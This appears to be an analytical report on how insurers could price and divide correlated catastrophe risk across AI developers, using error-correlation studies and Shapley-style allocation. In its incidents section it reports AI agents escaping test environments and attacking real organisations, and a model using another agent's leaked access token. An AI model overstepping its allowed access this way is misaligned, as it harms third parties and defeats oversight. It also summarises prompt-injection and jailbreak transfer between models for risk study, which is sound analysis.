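In both worlds each firm fails about once in 50 years, so its claims history looks the same. Even a perfect audit of one firm would put its annual risk of failure at 1.99 percent either way. The worlds differ only in how often firms fail together, and years with joint failures are rare even when half the risk is shared. The chance of going ten years without one is 90 percent in the shared world and 99 percent in the other, so such a decade is almost no evidence of which world the insurer is in. An insurer would have to wait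 about 290 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a joint failure in the shared world.

A single year in which all three firms fail is far more informative, because it is about 1,270 times as likely in the shared world. An insurer that had given that world a 1 percent chance would have to raise its estimate to about 93 percent, but only after paying out $3 billion.

The insurer therefore has to estimate the shared part of the developers' risk in some other way. It can list what the developers have in common, test whether their models fail in the same situations, and study small incidents, which happen often enough that several developers sometimes have them at the same time.

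### What developers have in common

Trout and colleagues sort the sources of accumulation risk into single points of failure, correlations, in which one outside trigger hits many separate systems, and systemic risks, which arise when systems interact. They report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 percent of deployments of these models, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60 percent of the cloud computing on which AI agents run.

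Trout and colleagues mostly have in mind an insurer of the businesses that use AI, which would receive claims from thousands of customers if one popular model had a defect. An insurer of the developer would instead face one enormous claim. The 80 percent figure therefore shows how large a single developer's loss could be, but it is little help in judging whether two developers would fail together. The cloud figure is more relevant to that question. An outage at a cloud company would seldom be a catastrophe by itself, but an intruder who got into its systems might reach the models of every developer that rents its machines.

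Other shared causes are technical. Trout and colleagues list tampering with data that many developers train on, jailbreaks that work on nearly every model, prompt injections that pass from agent to agent, and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of these kinds, but none has yet caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues think the industry's fast pace helps, because companies rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives a hidden flaw less time to do damage than asbestos had. But this only applies to flaws that a rebuild removes, and a weakness that comes from training methods or data common to all the companies would probably return in the next model.

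A court ruling can also be a shared cause. An appeal ruling that widened developers' liability would raise every developer's expected payments at once, even if none of their models had become more dangerous. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

Some arrangements limit the damage. Developers keep several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications have a second provider ready to take over. Insurers exclude large failures of the underlying models and keep policy limits low. Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is low or manageable for now. But an insurer that covers the developers themselves can't exclude failures of the underlying model, because that is the risk its customers want to insure.

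### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

A second provider is a good safeguard only if its model fails at different times from the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions that covered 349 and 71 models. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

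| | Agreement if models guessed at random | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard with 349 models | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Leaderboard with 71 models | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Some of this agreement is to be expected, because certain wrong answers tempt people as well as models. More worryingly, more accurate models agree more. On the smaller leaderboard, a pair's agreement was about 2 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers, and also found that mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. The models of frontier developers, the companies for which catastrophe cover matters most, may therefore make the most similar mistakes.

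Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded sensibly to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remainders were correlated between models, more strongly for capable ones, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The result needs repeating with more models, because a single unusual one among seven affects six of the 21 pairs.

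Their formula for the consequences applies equally well to an insurer's portfolio. Suppose that *n* firms have equally variable losses, with variance σ², and that any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average loss per firm is

variance = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *n* + ρσ²

As the insurer adds firms, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues call the second term a floor, and in their experiment it was about half the variance of a single model. In the three-firm example, the correlation between any two firms' failures is also about 0.5, so covering all three firms would leave the insurer with about two-thirds of one firm's variance, and covering a hundred would still leave about half. If the failures had separate causes, the figures would be a third and a hundredth.

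The correlation ρ between *n* sources can also be expressed as an equivalent number of independent sources, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. Ten agents from different families were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more would not raise that number above about 2.5.

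Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a higher average error correlation of 0.77 for older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The method probably overstates how similar the models' errors are. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so a surprising event pushes all the errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have a correlation of 1 even if they worked independently.

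An insurer can't use any of these correlations directly in the beta-factor model, because they describe everyday wrong answers and beta concerns rare disasters. Tests of whether an attack on one model also works on another are closer to what beta describes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks that had worked against the most resistant model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, also succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had worked against the least resistant model worked on Opus.

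This lopsidedness matters because the beta-factor model treats all firms alike. Suppose a careful developer's safeguards fail in 1 percent of years and a careless rival's fail in 4 percent. Suppose also that any technique that defeats the careful developer has a 60 percent chance of defeating the rival too. The two then fail together in 0.6 percent of years, which is 60 percent of the careful firm's risk and 15 percent of the careless firm's. As a developer fixes its own weaknesses, more of its remaining risk comes from weaknesses that all developers share.

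### When one developer's model raises the risk from others

When one developer's model is stolen or published for download, every other developer's model can become easier to misuse. Anyone with a copy can look for ways around its safeguards without a company watching for repeated attempts. The attack tests suggest that some of what they learn will work on other companies' models. Trout and colleagues point out that a new release can change everybody's risk even when it contains no flaw, because it can do something new. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown flaws in software. Thieves with such a model might use it to steal other developers' weights.

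A simple correlation between two developers' risks leaves out whose risk rises after a model is stolen, and when. Suppose that a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of having its weights stolen, and that a rival has a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic loss, which rises permanently to 4 percent if the theft happens. After ten years there is an 18 percent chance that it has happened, so the rival's yearly chance of a catastrophic loss, averaged over both possibilities, is about 1.55 percent, even though the rival has changed nothing. If nobody has noticed the theft, an insurer that inspects the rival's safeguards will still estimate 1 percent. It ought to raise that estimate to 4 percent as soon as the theft becomes public.

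Copying can also happen without theft. A company can train its model on another model's answers without having to tell anyone, and this may transfer weaknesses along with skills. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and a model from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both missed. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Whatever the explanation, an insurer that covered both as unrelated risks would be making a mistake it could have avoided with a cheap multiple-choice test. Lighter copying would be harder to detect because strong models often agree anyway.

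### Agents and companies that react to each other

AI agents from different companies increasingly meet in markets and on websites. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* that groups of agents may behave harmfully in ways that nobody could predict from each agent's properties. They also expect accountability to be difficult because many parties contribute a little to each outcome. In a small example from AISI's tests in July, an OpenAI model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, an interaction that a test of either model alone would have missed.

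Trout and colleagues describe a study in which two agents received the same fraudulent message. Each correctly judged it to be fake, but they then took each other's agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were watching. Ross and colleagues come closest to measuring such effects, using a simulated market. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as more of them took part. The researchers then showed all the traders the same comments, which claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's true value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Each simulation used copies of a single model, so the results show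 how one model's copies can fail together but not how much a mix of models from different companies would help.

Competition also links developers. If one company shortens its safety testing to release a model sooner, its rivals have a reason to do the same. This affects an insurer differently from a shared contractor. Suppose that in half of all years the companies are racing and each has a 3 percent chance of a catastrophic loss, while in the other half each has a 1 percent chance. Within each kind of year, their failures are independent. Across all years, each company's average chance is 2 percent, and the chance that all three fail together is 0.0014 percent. That is less than twice the 0.0008 percent for companies with a steady 2 percent chance, and far below the 1 percent in the shared-cause example.

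Racing therefore increases risk mainly by making every firm riskier, and only slightly by making their failures coincide. This helps an insurer of several developers somewhat, because it can find rushed testing by inspecting each company separately. But a developer's rating may go out of date when a competitor announces a new model, and the insurer would see no sign of this inside the developer itself.

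### Five incidents, four companies and one contractor

This summer's testing incidents are the nearest thing to a joint record of developers' failures. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran itself. Anthropic then reported that its models had broken into three outside organisations, OpenAI disclosed a second breach, and Meta disclosed one of its own. These later cases all happened in tests by Irregular, an Israeli company that had mistakenly left its test machines connected to the internet. Irregular called them "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In September, it said that a breach at Google was part of the same issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

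Public records are inconsistent in how they count breaches during AI security testing. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, treats OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's breaches as one event. Another entry, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), records Meta's separately, so a modeller who counted entries would count Meta's breach twice.

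Counted by company, there were five incidents: OpenAI's at Hugging Face, and one each for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google through Irregular. The four through Irregular shared a cause, so there were two separate causes, and the simplest estimate of beta is four in five. Including AISI's tests, in which models from both OpenAI and Anthropic went out of bounds, would raise it to six in seven.

An insurer should not trust that figure much. Martin reports that Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected, so outsiders don't know how many developers used the same set-up without an incident. The discoveries were also connected. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and companies that search at the same time will find incidents at about the same time. Finally, a contractor's mistake could easily cause small test incidents at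 several developers at once, but it is less likely to make several developers lose their model weights or assist a biological attack.

The incidents do show how several parties' contributions combine. Irregular made the mistake about internet access, but the models then attacked real organisations. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* quotes Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, making this point, which suits his company. Anthropic attributed its case to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that both sides could have checked. According to the article, testers usually tell a model that it is in a safe environment, often disconnected from the internet, and that it should do whatever its goal requires. Sometimes they set it an impossible task. This practice is common across the industry, and it teaches a model to treat everything it meets as a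 legitimate target.

| Incident | Developer's part | Contractor's part | Shared practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Built a test environment that its own agents escaped | None | Testing hacking skill with safeguards switched off |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Its models attacked real targets; it did not confirm the set-up | Left internet access on | Telling models that nothing around them is real |
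| OpenAI, Meta and Google through Irregular | Their models attacked real targets | The same mistake | The same instructions |

Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system* stresses that the Hugging Face case, in the first row, differs from the others because no outside tester gave the model access by mistake. An insurer has good reason to hold that incident against OpenAI alone. In the other cases, either correct settings or a model that stopped when it reached a real company's system would have prevented the breach. Clearer instructions might have been enough too, since they prevented nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets in AISI's simulation. When removing any one of three contributions would have prevented the whole loss, an insurer could attribute all or none of the loss to each, so it needs a rule for dividing it.

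Irregular could not pay for a catastrophe, whatever its share of the blame. The Indian Express reports that it has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million from investors. If a mistake like this one led to a $1 billion loss and the developers' insurers tried to recover the money from Irregular, they would get back less than a tenth of it. In effect, they insure Irregular as well, and an insurer that covers all four developers insures it four times.

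News of the problem also reached the public slowly. Constantin reports that Irregular told the four companies in late July, and that they disclosed it over a span of seven weeks, with Google last. An insurer that renewed Google's cover in August using only public information would have known that the other three companies were affected, but not that Google was. Requiring contractors to notify insurers directly would close that gap.

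Developers could reduce the shared part of the risk by hiring different testers. If each tester were as likely as Irregular to make a mistake, this would leave each developer's own expected loss unchanged but make it far less likely that all of them fail in the same year. A premium based only on a developer's own expected loss gives the developer no reason to switch testers.

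## Dividing the shared risk between developers

A jailbreak that works on every developer's model can cause a disaster even if no company has made a mistake of its own. An insurer that has estimated the chance of such a disaster still has to decide how much of that risk to include in each company's premium. An example with three imaginary developers, A, B and C, shows the arithmetic.

Each year A has a 1 percent chance of causing a $20 billion loss through its own fault, and B and C have a 0.5 percent chance each. There is also a 1 percent chance that an attacker causes the same loss through a weakness that all three models share. The attacker needs only one model, so this chance is the same whether one developer is operating or all three are. The four causes are independent, and if two occur in one year, the loss is still $20 billion.

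A year passes without a loss only if none of the four causes occurs. The total chance of a loss is therefore 1 − 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.99, or 2.968 percent, and the expected loss is $593.5 million a year. Leaving out the missing developers' own faults gives the risk for each smaller group:

| Developers operating | Chance of a loss | Expected loss, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
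| B alone, or C alone | 1.495% | 299.0 |
| A alone | 1.990% | 398.0 |
| B and C | 1.988% | 397.5 |
| A and B, or A and C | 2.480% | 496.0 |
| All three | 2.968% | 593.5 |

The table assumes that no rival replaces a missing developer, since a replacement as careless as A would reduce A's contribution to zero. In the formulas below, *v*(S) is the chance of a loss when only the developers in group S are operating.

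### Three ways to use the same table

The stand-alone contribution is the risk a developer would create if it were the only one:

stand-alone contribution of *i* = *v*(*i* alone)

For A this is 1.990 percent, and for B and C it is 1.495 percent each. These figures add up to 4.980 percent, well above the true total, because each one includes the full risk from the shared weakness.

The leave-one-out contribution is the fall in total risk if one developer disappeared and the others carried on:

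leave-one-out contribution of *i* = *v*(everyone) − *v*(everyone except *i*)

Removing A lowers the risk from 2.968 to 1.988 percent, a drop of 0.980 percentage points. Removing B or C lowers it by 0.488 points each. These drops add up to 1.955 points, so about a third of the risk is not assigned to any developer. Most of that third comes from the shared weakness, which would be just as dangerous without any one of the three. The rest comes from years in which two causes occur together.

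The Shapley share comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on dividing the gains from cooperation. If the developers entered the market one at a time, each would add some amount of risk. That amount depends on the order of entry, so a developer's Shapley share is the average amount it adds over all possible orders.

| Order of entry | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
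| A, B, C | 1.990 | 0.490 | 0.488 |
| A, C, B | 1.990 | 0.488 | 0.490 |
| B, A, C | 0.985 | 1.495 | 0.488 |
| B, C, A | 0.980 | 1.495 | 0.493 |
| C, A, B | 0.985 | 0.488 | 1.495 |
| C, B, A | 0.980 | 0.493 | 1.495 |
| Average, in percent | 1.318 | 0.825 | 0.825 |

Every row adds up to 2.968 percent, so the averages do too. The general formula does the same thing without listing the orders:

Shapley share of *i* = Σ [*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S)]

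The sum runs over every group S that does not include *i*, where *s* is the number of developers in S and *n* is the total number. With three developers, the weight is 1/3 for entering an empty market, 1/6 for joining each possible single competitor and 1/3 for joining both. In money, the three rules give these charges, with small differences from rounding:

| $ million a year | A | B | C | Sum |
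|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 398.0 | 299.0 | 299.0 | 996.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 196.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 391.1 |
| Shapley | 263.7 | 164.9 | 164.9 | 593.5 |

In each row of the entry table, the first developer to arrive bears all the risk from the shared weakness. Each of the three developers is first in a third of the orders, so each bears a third of that risk. A's 1.318 percent is 0.333 from the shared weakness plus 0.985 from its own fault, and B's 0.825 percent is the same 0.333 plus 0.491 from its own fault. If the chance of the shared event were 2 percent instead of 1, each developer's bill would rise by about $65 million, and A's and B's bills would be proportionally closer.

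Three developers can form seven groups and five can form 31, but 20 contributors can form more than a million, so computers usually estimate the average from a random sample of orders. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated economies, markets and social networks in which AI agents had caused a crash or some other extreme event. They treated each action by each agent as a separate contributor. In a test with four agents and five time steps, a sample of 1,000 usually came very close to the exact answer.

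They could measure the risk of each group by rerunning the simulation and replacing some of the actions with ones that experts had marked as safe. An insurer can't rerun last year without Google, so it would have to get the numbers for its table from a catastrophe model. Murray and colleagues also took their numbers from a model when they used Shapley values to divide the growth in cybercrime losses between risk factors.

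### Charging by order of arrival

Insurers had to deal with order of entry long before they considered AI. *An Application of Game Theory*, a 1998 paper by the actuary Donald Mango, studies the risk load on catastrophe policies, which is the part of the price that pays for the volatility a customer adds to the insurer's results. Insurers usually calculated the volatility of the whole portfolio with and without the new customer and charged for the difference. This works while an insurer is building its portfolio, because each new customer pays for the volatility it adds. But when every policy comes up for renewal a year later, the method treats every customer as the last to arrive.

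In Mango's example, an insurer needed a total risk load of $1,579.14 from a large customer, X, and a small customer, Y.

| Method | X | Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added standard deviation, X signed before Y | $1,461.71 | $117.43 | $1,579.14 |
| Added standard deviation, both renewing | $1,376.27 | $117.43 | $1,493.70 |
| Added variance, both renewing | $1,553.08 | $226.13 | $1,779.21 |
| Shapley share of variance | $1,453.05 | $126.10 | $1,579.14 |
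| Variance shared in proportion to losses | $1,513.59 | $65.56 | $1,579.14 |

An insurer that uses the leave-one-out method at renewal collects too little if it measures volatility by standard deviation and too much if it uses variance, the square of the standard deviation. With variance, it charges both customers for the full effect of their losses coinciding. Mango pointed out that the assumed order of entry could even determine whether an insurer accepted or declined a customer.

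A rule based on actual order of arrival would charge whichever frontier developer came first for the whole shared weakness. If that was A, it would pay $398 million, while B and C would each pay less than $100 million. This might be fair if A had invented the flawed method and the others had copied it, but otherwise it would penalise A for being early.

### What each rule rewards

Suppose A retrains its model so that the shared jailbreak no longer works on it. Attackers use the jailbreak on B or C instead, so the total risk remains 2.968 percent. In the table, only A's stand-alone risk changes, falling from 1.990 to 1 percent. A's Shapley share falls from 1.318 to 0.988 percent, which saves it $66 million a year. B's and C's shares each rise by 0.165 points, or $33 million a year. B and C now each pay slightly more than A, although each is only half as likely to cause a loss through its own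 fault.

Under leave-one-out, A saves nothing by removing the weakness. A's actions don't affect the risk in a world without A, so A's charge changes by exactly as much as the total risk does, and here the total has not changed. This incentive is exactly right for a developer acting alone, but it gives each of the three a reason to wait for the others. Suppose the repair costs each developer $50 million a year. If all three make it, the total risk falls by $196 million a year, which is more than the combined cost of $150 million. But the first two developers to make the repair save nothing, and the last saves the entire $196 million.

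Under the Shapley rule, if A repairs first, B second and C third, they save $66 million, $99 million and $198 million respectively. Each would make the repair whatever the others did. But if C is a foreign company that never repairs its model, A and B would spend $100 million a year without reducing the risk, and they would still collect discounts. C would have to fund those discounts. Its share would rise to $297 million a year, which it might not pay.

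The rules hardly differ on risks that a developer controls alone. If A cuts the probability of its own fault from 1 to 0.5 percent, the total expected loss falls by $98.0 million a year. A saves the same amount under leave-one-out, $98.5 million under Shapley and $99.0 million under the stand-alone rule. An insurer could use any of the three to set a discount for such improvements.

An insurer using leave-one-out could collect the full $593.5 million by raising every charge by the same percentage. The bills would be $297.5 million for A and $148.0 million each for B and C. If A then halved its own fault, its bill would drop by $132 million for an improvement worth $98 million, because scaling divides the shared weakness in proportion to each company's own faults. Banks sometimes scale charges this way when they divide their capital between business units. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation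 to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, warns that scaled charges are generally no longer a reliable guide to which business the bank should expand.

Another possibility is to assign each developer a fixed share of the total loss. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*, studied supply chains in which a firm hit by a disruption has to cancel one of its contracts, the affected partner has to cancel one of its own, and so on. If each firm pays only for the direct loss it causes its partner, the first firm may avoid a single large loss by starting a long chain of small ones that costs far more overall. They show that firms choose the path with the smallest total loss if each has agreed in advance to pay a fixed share of that total.

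AI developers face a similar choice when they discover a criminal gang on their systems. Closing the gang's accounts may send it to a competitor. A developer that pays only for attacks through its own model has no financial reason to warn the competitor, but one that pays a third of every loss does. However, fixed shares weaken each developer's incentive to prevent losses. If each developer paid a third of the total, A would save only about $33 million by halving its fault. This problem doesn't arise in the supply-chain model, because choosing the cheaper path costs the firm nothing.

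### What the axioms settle

Mathematicians justify the Shapley share by showing that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, applied the rule to banks and set out the conditions as follows:

- Additivity: the shares add up to the total.
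- Symmetry: the labels don't matter, so two members with the same effect on every group pay the same.
- The dummy axiom: a member that adds no risk to any group pays nothing.
- Linearity: if the total is a weighted average of several risk models, each share is the same weighted average of the shares under those models.

The first condition rules out both stand-alone and leave-one-out charges, since neither adds up to the total risk. Linearity is useful because no insurer will have a single AI risk model that it trusts. If one model puts the chance of the shared event at 1 percent and another at 3 percent, A's share is 1.318 percent under the first and 1.965 percent under the second. An insurer that finds them equally credible can charge for the average, 1.642 percent. Averaging the models first would give the same answer.

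Tarashev and colleagues also call the rule fair because any two members affect each other's share equally. If B were absent, A and C would divide the shared weakness and A would pay $297.5 million a year. B's presence lowers this by $33.8 million, to $263.7 million, and A's presence lowers B's charge by the same amount.

Symmetry is the most debatable condition because it leads to the equal split of the shared weakness. Mango asked what happens if one customer's loss in every event is 100 times another's. The Shapley share still splits equally the part of the variance that comes from the two customers losing money together, which he thought hard to justify. His alternative divides that part in proportion to each customer's loss in each event, so the small customer pays for about 1 percent of it. The shares still add up to the total. In his main example, this method nearly halves Y's risk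 load, from $126.10 to $65.56.

Suppose similarly that 80 percent of all use is of B's model and 10 percent each is of A's and C's, and that the insurer divides the shared part by use. Each developer pays its leave-one-out contribution plus its portion of the remaining $202 million:

| $ million a year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part divided equally (Shapley) | 263.7 | 164.9 | 164.9 |
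| Shared part divided by use | 216.3 | 259.5 | 117.8 |

A pays the most under the first division and B under the second. The two insurers could agree on every figure in the table of groups, and no further data about those risks would show which of them was right. But the facts do limit how the risk can be divided. In game theory, a division is in the core if it adds up to the total and charges no group more than the group would cost on its own. In the core, A pays between $196 million, its leave-one-out contribution, and $398 million, its stand-alone contribution. B and C each pay between $97.5 million and $299 million. Both divisions in the table are in the core.

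To choose a point inside the limits, somebody has to decide what should count, such as how many people use each model, which company introduced the flaw, or which could repair it most cheaply. An insurer can investigate each of these, but the findings won't show which should determine the bill. Garratt, Webber and Willison, in *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk*, studied banks whose losses might push the whole system past a critical threshold. They used a generalised Shapley value, which need not treat every order of the banks as equally likely. For AI developers, somebody would still have to justify the chosen probabilities.

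Courts make a similar choice between joint and several liability and market-share liability. A liability insurer has to follow the court's choice, even if it finds the axioms persuasive, but a government that set a charge on risk could choose its own rule.

### Losses that need several causes

The shared weakness would cause the loss through any one of the developers. The testing incidents at Irregular had the opposite structure, since correcting the settings, the model or the instructions would probably have been enough to prevent each breach. The three rules respond to the two structures very differently:

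| Share of the loss for each of three contributors | Stand-alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough to cause the loss | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| The loss needs all three | 0% | 100% | 33% |

The Shapley share is the same in both rows, but the two cases call for different incentives. When a loss needs all three contributors, any one of them can prevent it. If the expected loss is $300 million a year, a contributor that removes its part eliminates that loss but cuts its own charge by only $100 million. Leave-one-out would charge each contributor $300 million, which gives it the right incentive but collects $900 million for a $300 million risk.

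Epidemiologists have argued about this kind of double counting for decades. They usually measure an exposure's contribution by its attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without it, which is a leave-one-out contribution. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes an imaginary group of 1,000 people with 35 cases of disease. Smoking and asbestos together caused 21 cases that each needed both, smoking without asbestos caused nine, and asbestos without smoking caused four. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86 percent, and removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71 percent. The fractions add up to 157 percent (the article misprints the second as 61 percent and the sum as 147).

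The 21 joint cases appear in both fractions. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains such results with a model in which several component causes together make up a sufficient cause. The strength of one component then depends on how common the others are. If nobody worked with asbestos, smoking would cause only nine of these cases instead of 30, although cigarettes would be no less harmful in themselves. Similarly, a developer's contribution to a joint risk can change because of what a contractor or competitor does.

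The double counting is often harmless in public health. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, describes it as an opportunity, because health officials can prevent a jointly caused case by tackling whichever cause is easiest to remove. An insurer, however, has to charge each developer for its share, and if it added up fractions like these, it would charge for 157 percent of the loss.

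The effect of removing all the causes together is much less ambiguous than how to divide that effect among them. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* cites an estimate that removing ten major risk factors would prevent roughly 90 percent of strokes, but that figure doesn't determine each factor's share.

Adding separate estimates can give the wrong total even when the causes never overlap. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example of two exposures that no worker has together. A standard formula, applied to each exposure as if the other did not exist, attributes 16.7 percent of cancers to one and 37.5 percent to the other, for a total of 54.2 percent. The correct joint figure is 44.4 percent. Each calculation leaves the other exposure's cases out of the total number of cancers, which makes its own share too large. An insurer could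 easily make this mistake by adding risk estimates from separate studies of different companies.

Epidemiologists have several methods for dividing cases among causes so that the shares add up to the total. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, discuss a proposal by Eide and Gefeller to average each exposure's effect over all possible orders of removal, which gives the Shapley share. In the smoking example, this method attributes 19.5 cases to smoking, 14.5 to asbestos and one to neither. Mason and Tu propose using a single order when the causes follow one another in a chain. This would not help much in Irregular's case, where whichever cause an analyst removed first would account for the whole breach.

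Another method leaves the joint cases undivided. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns a weight to each combination of causes, so the 21 joint cases have their own category, and the weights add up to exactly 100 percent. For the three developers, this would mean reporting 0.980 percent for A's own fault, 0.488 percent each for B's and C's, and 1.012 percent for the shared weakness and coinciding causes. This summary best reflects what an insurer could know, but the insurer must still charge each premium to a particular developer.

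Climate researchers have recently attributed harm to individual companies. In a 2025 study in Nature, Callahan and Mankin used a leave-one-out method, comparing the actual world with one without a given company's emissions. They estimated that emissions linked to Chevron caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of losses from extreme heat from 1991 to 2020. Also in Nature in 2025, Quilcaille and colleagues studied 213 heatwaves and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. They found that, depending on the producer, one company's emissions were enough to make possible 16 to 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in a preindustrial climate. This second method resembles calculating a stand-alone contribution, because it adds one company's emissions to a world without the others.

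The choice of method would matter little if damage rose in proportion to warming. Suppose instead that damage rises with the square of warming, and that each of 40 companies has caused 2.5 percent of the warming. Each company's leave-one-out contribution is then 4.9 percent of the damage, its stand-alone contribution 0.06 percent, and its Shapley share 2.5 percent. The leave-one-out figures add up to 197.5 percent and the stand-alone figures to 2.5 percent. Mango's variance method overcharged at renewal because variance also grows with the square of the loss.

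A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, so an equal charge per tonne is easy to defend. No comparable unit measures how much each developer has contributed to a weakness that all their models share.

### Dividing the worst years

The charges described so far are shares of an expected loss. An insurer also needs capital for its worst years, and a policy's share of that capital can be very different from its share of the expected loss.

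In a modified example, each developer has its own $1 billion policy with the same insurer, and the shared event makes all three policies pay in full. The expected loss is $19.9 million a year for A and $14.95 million a year each for B and C. The insurer measures its risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of years. The shared event happens in 1 percent of years and costs the insurer $3 billion, so the expected shortfall is $3 billion.

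Euler allocation divides this amount by asking how fast the total would grow if one policy became slightly larger. If *L* is the total loss, *Lᵢ* is the loss on policy *i* and ρ is the measure of risk, then

Euler contribution of *i* = rate of change of ρ(*L* + *hLᵢ*) with respect to *h*, at *h* = 0

For expected shortfall, policy *i*'s contribution to the capital is its average loss in the worst 1 percent of years. All three policies pay in full in those years, so each contributes $1 billion. A accounts for 40 percent of the expected loss but only a third of the capital.

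If B removes the shared weakness from its model but becomes more careless in other ways, so that its yearly chance of a loss stays at 1.495 percent, its expected loss doesn't change. But B now seldom has a loss in the same year as A and C, so the expected shortfall falls to just over $2 billion, and B contributes less than $40 million of it. Switching to a different but equally error-prone testing contractor would have a similar effect.

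Tasche shows that Euler contributions add up to the total risk whenever doubling every policy doubles the measured risk, as it does with expected shortfall. They are also the only contributions that reliably show which policies are worth expanding. If a policy earns a higher return on its share of the capital than the whole portfolio earns, writing slightly more of it improves the portfolio's return. He also proves that, for risk measures that recognise diversification, leave-one-out contributions never exceed Euler contributions, so the leave-one-out contributions can add up to less than the total.

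Euler allocation assumes that each loss already belongs to a policy. In the original example, there is no agreement about whose policy the single $20 billion loss belongs to, so a court decision or some other rule is needed to assign it first. The results are also sensitive to rare events in the simulation. In a run of 10,000 simulated years, the worst 1 percent is only 100 years, and Tasche cites research that found estimates of risk contributions to be very volatile.

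Tarashev and colleagues show how unstable the shares can be under a different risk measure, the loss that a system exceeds only once in 1,000 years. They modelled ten banks, five that each held 7 percent of the system's liabilities and five that each held 13 percent. Each bank had a 0.27 percent chance of failing, and a failure cost 55 percent of its liabilities. They compared two ways of dividing the risk. The first, which resembles Euler allocation, uses a bank's participation, which is its expected loss in the system's worst events. The second uses its contribution, which is the Shapley average of the tail risk it adds to every possible group of banks.

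| Share of risk assigned to the five large banks | Participation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Failures less correlated | 100% | 66% |
| Failures more correlated | 0% | 72% |

With the lower correlation, the 1-in-1,000 loss happened to equal the loss from two large banks failing. With the higher correlation, it equalled the loss from four small banks failing, so the participation method assigned all the risk to those four. Expected shortfall makes such jumps less extreme because it averages over many bad outcomes, although the two methods can still rank banks differently.

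Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016) prove in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* that, under the contribution method, a bank's share of the risk rises faster than its size, other things being equal. In one of their examples, which uses expected shortfall, three large banks were each about five and a half times as big as each of 25 small ones, but each had about 18 times the share of the risk. A developer whose failures would cost twice as much as a rival's could therefore owe more than twice as much under this method.

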